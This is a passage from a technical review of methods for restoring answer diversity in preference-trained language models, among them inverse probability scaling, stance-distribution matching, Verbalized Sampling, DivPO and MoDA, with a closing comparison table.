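| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains of any remedy here, and both methods used a KL penalty, the same rewards and the same number of samples. However, the share on the causal puzzles ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the limit on very large rewards. The table shows the result for the best setting.

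Applying the method to human preferences raises a problem that doesn't arise with the puzzles. The method makes probabilities proportional to the reward, which only makes sense if a reward of zero has a meaning, and preference comparisons don't determine the zero point. For an 80–20 vote, scores of 0 and 1.39 would give the minority's answer no probability, while the equally valid scores of 10 and 11.39 would give it 47%. Using $e^{r}$ as the reward would remove this ambiguity and would reproduce the 80–20 split if training reached its ideal end point. Sinha and colleagues didn't test the method on chat or human preferences, and they note that it doesn't work directly with PPO, which relies on estimated values instead of answer frequencies.

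Long answers cause a second problem because two stories are almost never identical. Each story then makes up $1/16$ of a group of 16, and dividing every reward by the same number changes nothing after normalisation. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) count similar answers instead of identical ones. They turn each answer into an embedding and divide its reward by a sum that grows with the number of close neighbours.

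In a navigation test with four equally good destinations, GRPO always went to the same one. The new method went to each between 24% and 26% of the time. Its average reward was 4.59, compared with 6.96 for GRPO, because it aimed for the full spread of good positions while GRPO stayed close to the exact centre of one destination. The researchers also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator, and both the prompts and the images became more varied. They haven't tested chat answers, where the result would depend on how the embedding measures similarity and on the distance within which answers count as neighbours. The method changes nothing if that distance is very small and treats all answers alike if it is very large.

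### Setting the shares of viewpoints directly

With all these objectives, how often each view appears depends on the reward or the reference model. In stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues introduced in October 2026, the developer instead sets a target, such as half the answers on each side of a question, and training adds a penalty for departing from it.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the optimal policy differs from standard RLHF's only in how often it expresses each viewpoint, and that the relative probabilities of answers within a viewpoint stay the same. The viewpoints' shares end up between RLHF's and the target. With a reference model that expresses both views equally often, $\beta=0.1$ and a penalty of weight 1 for missing a 50–50 target, the policy expresses the majority's view 78% of the time after an 80–20 vote, compared with 99.9999% under standard RLHF.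 A heavier penalty would bring the share closer to half.

In practice, a language model rates where each answer falls between the two sides on a scale from 1 to 7, and training compares the ratings, pooled across all relevant questions, with the target. A policy could therefore meet the target by always taking the same side on any given question, as long as it took different sides on different questions. Dierking and colleagues consider this a more natural aim than making a model switch sides when someone repeats a question. But it means the method can succeed without restoring any variety in the answers to a single prompt.

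The two preliminary runs used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model pushed answers towards one side of one cultural value, while the target applied to a different value.

| Value with the target | Divergence from target, before → after | Rewarded side of the other value, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to authority | 0.58 → 0.24 | 43% → 97% |
| Individual or group | 1.12 → 0.67 | 82% → 91% |

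The "before" figures come from the untrained model for the divergence and from the first saved checkpoint for the rewarded side. The mix of views moved towards the target while the reward still had its usual effect on the other value. In the second run, much of the improvement came from fewer neutral answers, which fell from 24% to 14% because the target allowed none. The choice of target matters a lot, since many users might prefer a balanced answer to one that takes a side. The same language model rated answers during training and in the final test, so some of the gain may reflect how that model rates answers. The researchers haven't tested whether the method preserves a model's ability to take another view on request.

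### Raters who prefer familiar text

A changed objective can't correct a bias that is already in the raters' choices. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that feels familiar, typical or easy to process. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In nearly 7,000 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, they found that people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

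To see how this leads to collapse, suppose a rater's score for an answer is its real value $v(y)$ plus a bonus for familiarity, $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Putting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\,e^{v(y)/\beta}.$$

Under standard theory, training should preserve the reference model's ratio between two answers of equal value. With the familiarity bonus, training raises that ratio to a power above 1. For $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 6, so a 60–40 split in the reference model becomes 92–8. This happens even though the answers are equally good and no group of raters has outvoted another.

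An objective that matched the raters' choices perfectly wouldn't remove the bias either. With the entropy bonus that gives exact preference matching, the policy's odds for two equally valuable answers would be the reference model's odds raised to the power $\lambda$. If one answer is a thousand times as likely as the other under the reference model and $\lambda=0.5$, the policy would give the familiar answer 97% of the time, because raters would choose it that often.

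The HelpSteer result is consistent with this account but doesn't fully establish it, because text to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised, even when correctness ratings are equal. Preferring the clearer of two correct answers isn't a bias. Other evidence also supports the account, such as the small poetry contest in which people's overall preference was associated with pleasantness rather than originality.

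### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, rather than for one joke, and the program picks one from the list. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a single typical joke, but a typical list of five contains jokes that differ from one another, so the model can give a typical reply and still produce variety.

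In creative writing, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests, and more capable models tended to benefit more. The researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Since the model's weights don't change, the increase shows that at least some of the missing answers are still available after post-training. NoveltyBench gave similar evidence, since models that could see their earlier answers produced roughly as much variety as eight people.

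But a successful prompt is little evidence of why the model collapsed, because asking for a list should help whether the narrowing came from familiar-text bias, a small $\beta$ or uniform SFT examples. A test of the bias itself would train two models, one on the original ratings and one on ratings corrected for familiarity, and compare the variety of their answers. Prompting for a list also takes more computation, since the model must write several answers for each one it uses. It helps only people who know to ask this way, or whose software does it for them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes its own training method, describes prompting and similar techniques as only a partial remedy.

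### Training on answers that are good and rare

Choosing different training pairs is a more direct way to counter a bias towards common answers. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues sample a pool of answers to each prompt and score each answer for quality and for rarity within the pool. Each training pair consists of a rare, high-quality answer, which is preferred, and a common, low-quality one, which is rejected. The training loss is the same as in DPO.

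Lanchantin and colleagues report 45.6% more variety in invented personal profiles and 74.6% more in stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. The objective still sharpens whatever preference is in the data, but when the pairs favour rare answers, this sharpening increases variety. Diversity therefore depends on both the objective and the data, and a small $\beta$ need not produce uniform answers if the pairs favour varied ones.

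*Forty Shades of Blue* used this method, known as DivPO, as a baseline for a reinforcement learning method called MoDA. During MoDA training, Qwen3-8B answers each prompt six times, each time with a short instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Without that condition, the model could earn the bonus with irrelevant or garbled text. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, changes of language and faulty formatting.

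When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Its embedding distance was 0.482, against 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, and its average score on seven general benchmarks was 7 points higher than DivPO's. The embedding-distance comparison favours MoDA, however, because MoDA's training reward was an embedding distance, while DivPO learned from a different signal.

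With MoDA, the variety of answers also depends on the role instructions. Without them, the model is meant to behave as usual, which suits a question with one right answer. To get varied answers to an open-ended question, a developer would have to assign different roles to different users or requests.

### The remedies compared

The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable. The last column lists the most important gap in each method's evidence.

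| Remedy | What it changes | What improved | What it cost | What nobody tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Token probabilities when sampling | Variety, up to a point | Fluency, quickly | – |
| Preference-matching RLHF | Entropy bonus above a threshold | Match with the reward model (2.23 → 1.57) | Longer answers, higher perplexity | Variety in meaning across repeated answers |
| Soft Preference Learning | Separate weight for entropy | Variety in chat, hard problems with many attempts, calibration | Single-attempt accuracy, and quality at high settings | Stated confidence |
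| MARA | Reward of good but rare answers | Even split between two numbers; distinct chat answers with forward KL | Little on reward scores | Calibration |
| Inverse probability scaling | Reward divided by an answer's frequency | Valid solutions found (16% → 44%, 32% → 90%, 9.5% → 61%) | Sensitive to group size | Chat and human preferences |
| Stance-distribution matching | Target shares for viewpoints | Closeness to the target in two runs | Needs a chosen target and a reliable judge | Ability to take other views on request |
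| DivPO | Which answers form training pairs | Variety in profiles and stories | Little on win rates | Calibration |
| MoDA | Numbered roles and a bonus for difference | Embedding distance, different shades named | Variety only when roles are in use | Calibration |
| Verbalized Sampling | The request | Variety in creative writing (1.6 to 2.1 times) | Several answers written for each one used | Training on ratings corrected for familiarity |
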